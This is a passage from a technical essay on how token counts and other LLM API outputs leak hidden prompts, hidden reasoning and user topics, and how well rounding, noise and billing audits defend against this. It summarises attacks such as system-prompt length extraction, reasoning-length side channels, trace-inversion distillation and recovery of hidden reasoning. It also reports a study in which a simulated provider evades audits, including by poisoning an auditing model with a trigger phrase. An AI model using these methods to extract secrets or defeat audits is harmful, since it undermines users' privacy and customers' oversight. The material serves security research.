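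But the subscriber has to know how many units a request uses, which She-llac worked out from the unrounded fraction. Someone with only whole percentages would learn that the plan allows about 6,600 requests of this kind, which is probably what most subscribers want to know.

### Averaging a secret that varies

Hidden reasoning differs in length each time a model answers the same question, so an attacker compares average lengths, for example to see whether a model reasons longer when a hidden bit is 1.

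Natural variation in the token count means an attacker needs more readings to estimate the average, but it also lets them recover that average despite the rounding. A count that varies will sometimes land in one bucket and sometimes in the next, in proportions that depend on the average. If the rounding error is equally likely to be anywhere in a bucket of width *w*, its variance is *w*²/12. If the reasoning length has a standard deviation of 60 tokens, its variance is 3,600, and rounding to buckets of 64 adds 64²/12, or about 341. The number of readings an attacker needs is proportional to the variance, so rounding increases it by only about 9%.

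For example, suppose the two averages differ by 20 tokens, and the attacker wants that difference to be three times its standard error. This takes 162 readings for each value of the bit with exact counts, and 178 with buckets of 64 tokens. Rounding down also lowers both averages by about 32 tokens, but that cancels out in the comparison.

The calculation fails when the buckets are much wider than the natural spread. If the lengths follow a bell curve, buckets of 120 tokens distort the average by at most 0.3 of a token, but buckets of 240 can distort it by about 22, which is more than the difference the attacker is looking for. With buckets of 1,000 and averages of 480 and 500, almost every reading is 0, so averaging more readings won't separate the two cases.

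Wide buckets protect only lengths that are far from an edge. If the averages are 990 and 1,010 and the edge is at 1,000, about 43% of readings fall in the upper bucket for the first and 57% for the second. Roughly 250 readings for each value are enough to tell them apart, even though the buckets are 50 times as wide as the difference. An attacker who writes the prompt can ask for extra calculation to push the average towards an edge, or make the difference very large, as with Green's checksum.

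Averaging many coarse readings can reveal detail that a single reading hides, as an attack on Intel processors showed. These processors keep a running total of their energy use, and Linux once let any program read it. The total updates only about once a millisecond, in which time a processor can run millions of instructions. In *PLATYPUS*, Moritz Lipp and colleagues (2021) repeated the same operations many times and averaged the readings. This let them distinguish instructions, and even the data an instruction was processing, well enough to recover encryption keys. Linux responded by restricting the counter to administrators, and Intel changed the reported values on machines that use its protected memory areas, but neither fix relied on slowing the counter.

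### Combining figures

Sometimes a single subtraction reveals a count that the usage record omits. In the thread *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility* on Google's forum, a developer posted a record for Gemini 2.5 Pro that lists 758 prompt tokens, 102 completion tokens and a total of 1,725. The prompt and completion add up to 860. The other 865 tokens are the model's hidden reasoning, for which the record has no field. In another thread, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, the poster complains that this missing field makes reasoning hard to control, but the missing count can be calculated from the example there too, as 175 − 15 − 18 = 142 tokens.

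Subtraction works only if the observer knows what each figure includes. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens in the completion total, but Saplin, in *Grok 3 API*, found that xAI left them out for Grok 3 Mini. An observer who applied OpenAI's rule to xAI's figures would get the wrong answer.

Observers can also subtract one request's figures from another's. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, one member used this method to measure hidden formatting. A request with a 9-token developer message and a 10-token user message was counted as 30 input tokens. Deleting the developer message lowered the count by 13, and deleting the user message lowered it by 14, so each message carries four hidden tokens. The remaining three belong to a marker that opens the model's reply.

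An observer who reads a running monthly total before and after a colleague's request can subtract to find how many tokens the request used. Rounding the total to the nearest 1,000 tokens hides most small requests, but the error doesn't grow with use. After 1,000 requests, the rounded total is still within 500 tokens of the true one, so the average per request is accurate to within half a token. The provider would hide more by rounding each request separately, because the individual errors wouldn't cancel exactly.

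Group totals have a similar weakness. A company might hide individual usage and publish only team totals. If a manager can choose a team's members, the total for ten people minus the total for nine of them gives the tenth person's usage.

### The steps in real usage records

Several usage fields do come in steps, or used to. These are some examples from forum posts and documentation:

| Figure | Service or model | Example | Apparent step |
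|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | OpenAI o1-mini | 1,856 | 64 |
| Reasoning tokens | OpenAI o4-mini | 192 | 64 |
| Reasoning tokens | OpenAI GPT-5 | 512 | 64 |
| Reasoning tokens | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 21,064 | None |
| Reasoning tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Google's cloud | 78 | None |
| Cached tokens | OpenAI GPT-5 | 1,408 | 128 |
| Cached tokens | xAI | 98 | None |
| Cached tokens | DigitalOcean | 1,043 | None |

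OpenAI documented the step of 128 when it launched prompt caching, saying that the cached part of a prompt started at 1,024 tokens and grew in increments of 128. The count of 1,408 is eleven such steps. According to the guide, the count is exact from GPT-5.6 onwards. xAI's guide to prompt caching and DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference* give sample records with no visible step, though companies sometimes make up the numbers in samples.

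The step of 64 is harder to establish, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have documented it. Its reasoning guide says the usage record gives the "exact number" of reasoning tokens. But the three older counts in the table are all multiples of 64, and so is the 576 in a sample record for o1 from Microsoft's guide to prompt caching. If the counts could be any whole number, the chance of all four being multiples of 64 would be about one in 17 million.

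If only the reasoning count were rounded and the output total stayed exact, an observer could recover the lost detail by subtraction. Two records allow a check. The o4-mini record has a total of 214 tokens, with 192 for reasoning and 4 for the visible answer, "Hello, world!", which leaves 18. The o1-mini record, in the forum thread *Am I begin overcharged for o1-mini?*, has a total of 2,044, with 1,856 for reasoning and 170 for the visible answer, which also leaves 18.

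If the total were exact and only the reasoning count were rounded, subtracting one from the other should leave a remainder that varies by up to 63 tokens between requests, and two identical remainders would be a 1-in-64 coincidence. More likely, the total moved in the same steps as the reasoning count, plus 18 tokens of formatting. Either OpenAI calculated the total from the rounded count, or the models produced reasoning in blocks of 64 tokens. In both cases, subtraction gives no more detail than the reported reasoning count.

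Two records are weak evidence, and OpenAI warns developers not to assume a fixed gap between reported and visible output. One run in the o4-mini thread also did not fit the pattern. The user had capped the output at 1,100 tokens, the model reached the cap while still reasoning, and the record showed 1,100 reasoning tokens, which is not a multiple of 64. The cap may have cut the last block short, which would explain the count.

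Newer OpenAI models don't show this 64-token step. The forum thread *Gpt-5.6*, from July 2026, lists reasoning counts as small as 11 and 13. *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of language models on wildfire tasks, reports median reasoning counts between 0 and 55 for GPT-6 Astra, and multiples of 64 can't have a median of 55. The test used a gateway, which might have altered the figures, but it's hard to see how it would have made them finer-grained.

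The July thread also offers a strange example of how much a combination of figures can reveal. Its members had noticed that GPT-5.6's output totals were far too high. In one call, the model used 3,624 reasoning tokens and gave a four-character answer, but the reported total was 18,124. GPT-5.6 returns its hidden reasoning in several separate items, seven in this case, and the members worked out that the inflated total followed a formula:

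total = visible answer + reasoning × (number of items + 3) / 2

If the answer is counted as 4 tokens, the right-hand side is 4 + 3,624 × 5, or 18,124. Anyone could run the formula backwards, so even if OpenAI had rounded or removed the reasoning count, the faulty total would still have revealed it exactly in this call. Across 710 calls, the formula's typical error was 2.6%. An OpenAI employee passed the reports on to a specialist team.

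Rounding offers little protection in current OpenAI records because both figures that used to move in steps are now exact. Providers also don't seem to want to hide the reasoning count. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists a separate field for it at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fewer and wider classes

A provider could round much more coarsely, for example by rounding each count up to the next power of two. Counts from 1 to 8,192 would then have only 14 possible values, so one reading would reveal at most 3.8 bits.

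How much rounding adds to a customer's bill depends on which token count the provider charges for. Charging for the true count adds nothing, but the charge then reveals that count. If the provider charges for the rounded count, a customer who uses 4,097 tokens pays for 8,192, nearly twice as much. When counts are spread evenly within a rounding class, the average surcharge is about a third.

Even this does little against a user who can add text. The 1,000-token instructions from the earlier example would be reported as 1,024, like any length from 513 up. Finding the exact length takes nine further requests instead of six:

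| How the provider reports the count | Bits per reading, at most | Requests to find the 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 13 | 1 |
| In multiples of 64 | 7 | 7 |
| In powers of two | 3.8 | 10 |
| As the same value for everyone | 0 | Impossible |

Wide classes work much better when the attacker can't influence the requests. Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth proved this for timing attacks in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (2009). In their setting, a server scrambles each message before using its secret key, and delays every answer to the end of a time bucket. The attacker doesn't know the scrambled messages, so they can learn only from how often each response time occurred, not from the order. With *m* possible times and *n* readings, each count is between 0 and *n*, so there are at most (*n* + 1)*ᵐ* sets of counts, and the whole series reveals at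 most *m* × log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

With two buckets and 10,000 readings, that comes to 27 bits, compared with 10,000 if every reading could reveal a new bit. Losing 27 bits of a 2,000-bit encryption key is tolerable. The same limit protects usage figures much less, because 27 bits would be more than enough to reveal a user's medical interests or the length of an application's instructions.

The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing the messages. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives an example in which an attacker could use a program's running time to tell ten groups of secrets apart. Bucketing reduced the running times to two. But an attacker who knew the program's public input could watch how the bucket changed as that input varied, much as someone could by adding text to a prompt. By the paper's count, that attacker could still distinguish seven groups,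 though the paper lists eight.

Another method released results on a schedule that slowed down when a result was late. It left four groups, even against this better-informed attacker, but increased running time by 39.9%. The attacker needed about 320 guesses on average to find the secret, compared with about 100 after bucketing. In the worst case after bucketing, the attacker found the secret on the first guess.

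Padding removes the leak entirely only if it puts every answer in a single class. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) tested this kind of padding on a function that ran its loop once for one secret input and eleven times for another. Once both took equally long, the researchers could no longer tell the inputs apart. For language models, the equivalent would be to report and bill for every answer as if it had the maximum length, which hardly any customer would accept.

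### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Instead of rounding, a provider can add a random number to each reported figure. What this hides depends on how often the number changes.

Fresh noise, drawn separately for each reading, hides a single request quite well but averages out over many. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 200 tokens, on top of the natural 60. The variance rises from 3,600 to 43,600, so the attacker who needed 162 readings for each value of the bit now needs 1,962. Buckets of 64 raised that number only to 178. But an attacker who can send thousands of requests will still succeed, and every honest customer's usage record is typically wrong by a couple of hundred tokens.

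A provider could calculate the noise from a secret key and the text of the request, so that repeating a request gives the same noise and averaging doesn't remove it. The attacker would then change an unimportant word in each request to get new noise, and average as before.

The provider could prevent this by using one random number for the whole account. If it adds 137 to every count, no amount of repetition reveals the true count. Differences between readings remain exact, though, because the 137 cancels out. A user with one account couldn't learn the length of an application's hidden instructions, but could still tell that a developer had made them 50 tokens longer. Attacks like Green's would also still work, because they depend on differences. An attacker with several accounts could average across their different random numbers.

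Kohlbrenner and Shacham used fresh randomness to make their browser clocks tick at irregular moments, so a page could no longer rely on when a tick would occur. They aimed to reduce how much information a page could extract per second, and did not claim to stop the extraction altogether.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy is a way of choosing the noise to guarantee that changing one record in the data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher picks ε (epsilon). Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues set it out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and an observer who thought a claim about that record had a 50% chance of being true could become at most 73% sure of it.

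The noise has to be large enough to cover the most that one record can change the result. If an answer can have up to 8,192 tokens, the standard method with ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11,600 tokens. That makes the count for a single request useless but barely affects a large total. If a user sends 1,000 requests a month, averaging 2,000 tokens each, the total is 2 million tokens and the noise is about 0.6% of it.

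This protects each request but not the user's habits. Someone who asks about medicine every day leaves a trace in hundreds of requests, and the guarantee covers a change in only one. To hide a pattern that might affect all 1,000 requests, the provider would need 1,000 times as much noise, which would be almost six times the total. The inference that Chen measured relies on this kind of pattern.

Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. The values of ε add up over every result that includes the same record, so a provider has to treat ε as a budget. Suppose it publishes the month's running total each day, with fresh noise and ε = 1. A request from the first day is in all 30 totals, and together they allow a factor of e³⁰, which is too large to give any useful protection.

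A better design adds noise once to each day's total and then sums the noisy totals. Each request affects only one noisy total, so the budget for the month remains 1, but the errors accumulate to about 63,000 tokens by the end of the month, or 3% of this user's total. The provider also has to return the same noisy number every time someone looks at a given day. If administrators can view the same requests by user, by model and by API key, with separate noise for each view, the three views use three times the budget.

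An exact bill for the same usage would bypass all of this, since differential privacy makes no promise about figures published without noise.

### Limiting the number of readings

Since most of these attacks need repetition, a provider could limit how often anyone may read a usage figure. This wouldn't stop someone who adds text to find a fixed length, because that takes only seven requests, fewer than many ordinary conversations contain. It would slow averaging. At 50 readings a day, the attacker facing buckets of 64 would need about a week to collect the necessary 356 readings. With the 200-token noise, the attacker would need 3,924 readings, which would take nearly 80 days.

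Those figures assume one account. An attacker with ten accounts would need only eight days if the secret is the same for all of them, as is usually true of an application's instructions. Limits are most useful for secrets that change often. A developer who replaces a password in the instructions every week makes the 80-day attack pointless, but slowing the attack to 80 days would not protect a limit or a prompt that stays the same for a year.

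## How rich outputs change the threat

Along with usage figures, customers get the model's answer, and some services add a summary of the reasoning, an encrypted block containing the full reasoning, or the probabilities that the model gave to different words. These rich outputs can reveal many of the same secrets as the usage figures, often faster. A provider that coarsens its token counts may therefore gain a lot of protection or none, depending on what else the observer can see.

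### How much text can carry

An exact token count below 8,192 can reveal at most 13 bits per reading, by the limit in the previous section. For a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same limit is 500 × log₂(100,000), or about 8,300 bits, which is over 600 times as much.

Real answers fall far below this upper bound. An answer would reach it only if every token were equally likely, which would make the text gibberish. Most of an ordinary answer is also unrelated to any particular secret.

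In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how much different outputs help an attacker. They tried to make seven models reveal their hidden instructions, produce harmful content or restore text the models had been made to forget. An attack took about 1,000 queries with the answers alone, about 100 with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Making the models' output less random raised the number of queries needed.

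They relate the number of queries to the leak with a formula:

queries = log₂(1/ε) / *I*

Here ε is the error rate the attacker accepts and *I* is the number of bits about the target that one response reveals. For an error rate of 1%, 1,000 queries would correspond to about 0.007 bits per response, roughly a million times less than the ceiling. The paper presents the formula as a strict minimum on the number of queries, which can't be right, because a single response that revealed a yes-or-no secret would be enough for any ε. But the formula fitted the measured query counts well for attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

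### Observers who read the answers

For someone who reads the answers, the text is usually the larger channel in practice too. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put invented personal details into prompts and then asked for them, although the models were not supposed to repeat them. Across six model families and eleven types of detail, the models disclosed the information in 52.3% of tests, and in 86.3% when the prompt demanded step-by-step reasoning. Because these were direct requests, the rates don't show how often personal data appears in ordinary answers.

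A US social security number has nine digits, or about 30 bits. Green's attack, which infers a secret from the amount of hidden reasoning, would need about 300 requests to recover it at ten trials per bit. OpenAI's o3, which leaked the least of the six models that Ahrend and colleagues tested, revealed the number in 3 of 100 direct requests and in 24 of 100 requests with the step-by-step prompt. An attacker who can ask the model for the number would probably get it long before the length attack finished.

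Coarser usage figures therefore protect only information that a reader can't get from the text itself. They don't hide the answer's length, for example, because the reader can count its tokens with the right tokeniser.

The text can help an observer work out things it doesn't show directly, such as the amount of hidden reasoning, the length of an application's instructions, and whether a stranger's prompt is in the cache. Suppose a provider rounds the output total to the nearest 1,000 tokens and reports 3,000. The true total is between 2,500 and 3,499, so an observer who counts 300 tokens in the answer knows that the model used between 2,200 and 3,199 tokens for reasoning.

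### Observers who see no text

An administrator who has usage records but no text can learn more from rich outputs because their length can vary more. A service that answers only yes or no produces almost the same number of tokens every time, so the count reveals very little. If the developer also asks for an explanation, the length may depend on the answer. The attack in *Time Will Tell* used this dependence to distinguish labels.

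Longer outputs also make a fixed rounding step less useful. Suppose medical answers average 60 tokens and other answers 50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. An observer with exact counts can tell them apart with an AUC of 0.64. Rounding down to multiples of 64 lowers the AUC to 0.59.

If the company switches to a reasoning model and every output becomes 20 times as long, the averages rise to 1,200 and 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 400. The two groups overlap as much as before, so the AUC from exact counts is still 0.64, but rounding to multiples of 64 no longer lowers the AUC noticeably. The provider would have to round to multiples of 1,280 to restore the earlier protection.

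It's unclear how much more a reasoning model's output length reveals about a user's topics in practice. Chen compared bills with logs but left out output tokens.

### Training on answers and summaries

Providers hide reasoning partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation usually works much better with the reasoning than with the answers alone. According to *Caliber* (2026), Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns with more than 16 million requests from about 24,000 accounts.

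*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether hiding the reasoning prevents this. The method, trace inversion, trains a model to write detailed reasoning that fits the output a customer can see.

The experiment began with 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1, an open model, had answered with its reasoning visible. A language model condensed each piece of reasoning into a short summary, in the style of those that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini returns. Another model then learned to reproduce R1's full reasoning from the question, the answer and the summary.

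Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173. The trained model expanded each answer and summary into a long piece of synthetic reasoning. Finally, they trained a small "student" model on the synthetic reasoning and the real answers.

These are the scores of one student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics):

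| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% overstates the benefit of trace inversion, because training on the answers alone had made the student worse. The gain is 4.8 points over the untrained student. Over a student trained on R1's freely available reasoning, it is 3.8 points on MATH500, and there is no gain on JEEBench. MATH500 has only 500 questions, so scores in this range have a standard error of about 2 points, and the 3.8-point gain could be due to chance.

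This is partly because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so an attacker who has R1 hardly needs the other model. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing R1 with a much weaker open model. A student trained directly on that model's reasoning scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. With trace inversion, the scores were 73.2% and 31.6%. This is better evidence that GPT-5.4 mini's visible output contributed something, although the student trained with trace inversion still scored only 2 to 3 points higher than it did with no training.

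Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, used one model to reconstruct the reasoning of many different targets. They trained it on four families of open models to prefer the real reasoning behind an answer over an invented alternative. A student model trained on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.6-Luna's answers scored higher than one trained on the answers alone, by 8.93 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and by 6.40 points on MATH-500.

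Shen and colleagues also checked whether the reconstructions resembled the original reasoning, using open models whose reasoning they could see. A judge model compared two reconstructions for the same problem, one based on the target's own answer and one based on another model's answer with the same result. It preferred the one based on the target's answer 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An answer therefore contains limited evidence of the reasoning behind it. They describe the reconstructions as plausible and warn against treating them as verbatim records.

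They also repeated trace inversion without summaries. On GSM8K, it barely helped their smaller student when the answers came from DeepSeek (28.5%, compared with 27.2% untrained). They were promoting a rival method and had changed the underlying model, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

Usage figures play only a small part in this threat. Zhang and colleagues used the billed count of reasoning tokens to estimate the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning, and found that the summaries were typically about 4.2 times shorter. Rounding the count to multiples of 64 would have changed that estimate very little. A provider that wants to make its model harder to imitate needs to address the answers and summaries first.

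### Encrypted reasoning blocks

The size of an encrypted reasoning block reveals roughly how long the model reasoned. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported recovering hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes them as saying that they could no longer do so after telling the companies.

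Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare their results with, so they used the token counts instead. On 120 programming problems, they compared the length of the recovered text with the reported number of reasoning tokens. The two were close in most cases, which suggested that the recovered reasoning was complete. They assumed that the counts were exact because providers bill customers by them.

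The exact token counts helped to confirm this leak but did not cause it. A matching length is indirect evidence, since a wrong text can have the right number of tokens, but repeated matches on problems that need very different amounts of reasoning are quite persuasive. Reporting the counts in steps of 64 tokens would hardly have weakened this check for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Steps of several thousand would have made it much less useful, unless the researchers could work out the count from the price.

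### Probability scores as a precedent

Providers have tried making an informative output less precise before. A model that classifies images or records often returns a confidence score with its label, such as 97% for "cat". These scores leak information about the model and its training data, and rounding them was an early proposed defence.

In 2015, researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by changing an image slightly and measuring how the model's score changed. When they rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. At 0.1, it produced no image. They concluded that rounding was a simple and effective defence.

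A year later, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) were less optimistic. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, they copied entire models using the scores those models returned. The simplest kind of model multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight and adds a constant, so it has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Each exact score gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them.

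Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on this attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the labels. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy the simplest models, but they needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. They searched for inputs at which the label changes, much as a user can find the length of hidden instructions by adding text until a bucketed token count moves to the next bucket.

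Later attacks needed only a label, the coarsest form of a score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes how to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker adds noise to the record and measures how much it takes to change the label, which is a good substitute for the score. This worked about as well as attacks that used scores. Labels are still less dangerous in some respects. *OSLO* (2024) points out that label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few training records if the attacker wants to avoid false positives.

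In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) reconstructed faces using only the labels a model returned. They started from an image that the model assigned to the right person, tested variations in many directions, and moved away from those that changed the label. This produced better reconstructions than an existing attack that used scores. Labels can't contain more information than the scores they come from, so the improvement must be due to a better method. Rounding had stopped the 2015 attack but left information that a better attack could use.

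Tests on other services gave similar results. In *FaceLeaks* (2020), rounding scores to one significant figure left the AUCs of three inference attacks unchanged, at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ returned exact confidence values from their image services, while Google returned coarser ones. Coarsening Amazon's scores in the way Google does reduced the success of model copying by less than three points on each of four data sets.

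Language models also compute such a score for every token that could come next, and some APIs return these scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) showed in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that these scores could reveal a model's hidden size, the length of the list of numbers from which it computes its output. The queries cost less than $1,000 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

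If that list has 4,096 numbers, for example, the scores can vary in only about 4,096 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An attacker collects outputs until the number of independent ones stops rising. That number is the hidden size. She-llac recovered the Claude limits in a similar way, by collecting exact fractions until their least common multiple stopped changing.

It's hard to say how many providers still return token probabilities for their newest models. In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin wrote that many services exposed probabilities or readable reasoning. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return their models' reasoning as plain text. But *Caliber*, from August 2026, treats services that return scores as a current problem. It proposes adding noise to the scores, so that an attacker would need many more queries to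 average the noise out.

This history suggests that rounding usage figures may not hide information from a provider's own customers, who can choose their inputs and repeat them, as the attackers did in these experiments. It is much weaker evidence about administrators, who can only read old usage records.

### When the text is filtered, deleted or never logged

Usage figures may still matter even though text can carry more information, because a channel's capacity doesn't determine which secrets it reveals. A few token counts can carry a small secret that an observer wants, even if an answer that could carry 8,300 bits contains nothing about it.

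An application can filter its answers by scanning each one for personal data and blocking those that contain any. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of detector and found that none was the best for every model. But even a perfect detector would miss Green's attack, because detectors check only the text and the attack leaves the visible answer unchanged. If an application blocks an answer but still reports its token count, the count reveals how long the answer was. Better filtering therefore makes the usage figures more important, because they may be the only channel left.

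Deletion has a similar effect. In Helicone's self-hosted gateway, the text expires after three months but the metadata does not. Until then, someone with full access can read what a colleague asked, and the token counts add almost nothing. After that, only the counts, costs and model names remain.

Many organisations never log the text, so their administrators can't read users' questions. For them, Chen's method for finding frequent medical askers, which has an AUC of about 0.71, may provide the best available evidence. It would be of little interest to an administrator who could read the questions.

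Coarser usage figures can still help an organisation that keeps a text log if fewer people can open the log than the usage page. At OpenRouter, every member of an organisation can open the usage page. If only the security team can read the log, coarser figures would not protect an employee from that team, but they could make it harder for everyone else in the company to guess what the employee asks about.

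## What coarser figures cost customers who check their bills

Customers check their bills using the same figures that leak information. The forum members who noticed that GPT-5.6's output totals were far too high could compare each total with the reasoning count in the same record. If OpenAI had reported only a rounded monthly total, they might have noticed that the model had become expensive without being able to tell why.

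### What a customer can check

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. They counted tokens themselves, compared the results with the reported counts, and calculated what each request should have cost:

cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

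For example, a request with 4,000 input tokens, 3,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens should cost $0.038 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. A gateway that ignored the cache discount would charge $0.065. A customer who sees the cached count can spot this mistake, but a customer who doesn't can't tell it from a cache miss.

Lin and colleagues found charges that differed from the announced prices, and gateways that silently substituted one model for another. The cached-token count can also help customers detect substitution, because a different model can't reuse the first model's cache, so the count drops suddenly.

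Hidden reasoning is much harder to check. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a record from OpenAI's o4-mini with 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning. The customer can recount the answer's 326 tokens but has to trust OpenAI about the other 89%. One test of OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, and Wang and colleagues estimate that overstating the hidden part by 30% could have added more than $12,000.

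### How a provider could inflate the count

When customers pay per token, a provider earns more by reporting more tokens. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The provider can report a false number, or it can pad the reasoning with filler, such as repeated passages or text from related documents, and count that as well. Padding is harder to catch because the extra tokens exist.

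A provider can report a false token count even for visible text, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Portugal" could be three tokens or eight single-letter tokens, and the customer would see the same word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that a provider has no incentive to misreport the split only if the price depends linearly on the number of characters. Charging per character would work well for visible answers, whose characters customers can count, but it wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, which they can't see.

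A provider can also make the model do more work than the question needs. In self-consistency, the model solves a problem several times and takes a majority vote. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how a provider could run extra attempts, claim they were all necessary, and still pass a statistical audit. No token count can expose this, since the model did generate the tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) likewise argues that providers have an incentive to choose the amount of reasoning strategically.

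### CoIn and the hidden text

CoIn lets a customer check the number of reasoning tokens without reading them. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens and converts every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each token's data, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and gives that final hash to an independent auditor. The provider can't change any token afterwards without changing the final hash.

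The customer then picks some blocks at random, and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider reveals those tokens' embeddings and the hashes the auditor needs to recompute the final hash. This catches a provider that reports more tokens than it committed to. Two small neural networks check for padding by judging whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases on average when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. Sun and colleagues point out that adding fewer fake tokens is also less profitable, but 10% of a large company's bill is still a lot of money.

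CoIn's network for comparing blocks with answers also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, perhaps because real reasoning contains dead ends. CoIn therefore gives providers several chances to pass, but an honest provider that fails them all may have to show the original text to clear itself.

CoIn also creates a new leak. With blocks of 256 tokens, checking an honest answer reveals the embeddings of 38% of its blocks on average, and just under 4% of its tokens. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to reconstruct the text from this material, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. The material reveals far more than an exact token count does, although only the auditor receives it.

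### Predicting the count with PALACE

PALACE, the method from Wang and colleagues, needs no access to the hidden reasoning during an audit. It uses examples from the provider to train a small language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer, then flags reported counts that are too far from the prediction.

These are the results for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column compares the predicted total for the whole test set with the true total, apparently in percent:

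| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 16.7% |

PALACE can't settle a dispute about a single request, because about 40% of its predictions outside general reasoning are off by a third or more. It is more accurate on totals, but a provider that added 5% to every count could probably still go undetected.

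PALACE's errors are so large that coarser figures would hardly affect its results. Rounding to a multiple of 64 changes a count of 2,624 by at most 2.4%.

### How much a dishonest provider could add

In May 2026, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, attacked both methods and a third one, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025). The third method is for services that show the reasoning as text but could lie about how it splits into tokens. They didn't accuse any company of cheating. They simulated a dishonest provider and measured how many tokens it could add without detection:

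| Audit | What the provider did | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Repeated the whole reasoning many times | 1,469% |
| CoIn, rejecting exact duplicates | Added a few random tokens to each copied block | 687% |
| PALACE | Rewrote answers to be longer | 30% |
| PALACE | Planted a trigger phrase in the training data | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Overstated every tenth count and slightly understated the rest | 51% |

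A 1,469% increase turns an honest $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. But this attack is crude, and a check for exact duplicates would stop it. Hoque and colleagues also propose a check for near-duplicates, which they estimate would catch 95% of copies with one added token and wrongly flag 7.4% of honest responses. It would catch only 56% of copies with ten added tokens, and it isn't meant to catch newly written filler. A provider using a small model to write the filler could still add 770% under the original CoIn.

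The 247% attack on PALACE also has an obvious weakness, because each inflated answer must begin with the trigger phrase "Think harder". Customers would probably notice that eventually, unless only software reads the answers.

In the statistical audit, the auditor starts with one unit of play money. For each text, the auditor estimates how many tokens it should have and bets a little of the money that the provider's count will be higher. If the total grows to 20 units, the auditor accuses the provider. When the estimates are unbiased, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of being falsely accused. In the original tests, the method detected several kinds of cheating within about 70 answers.

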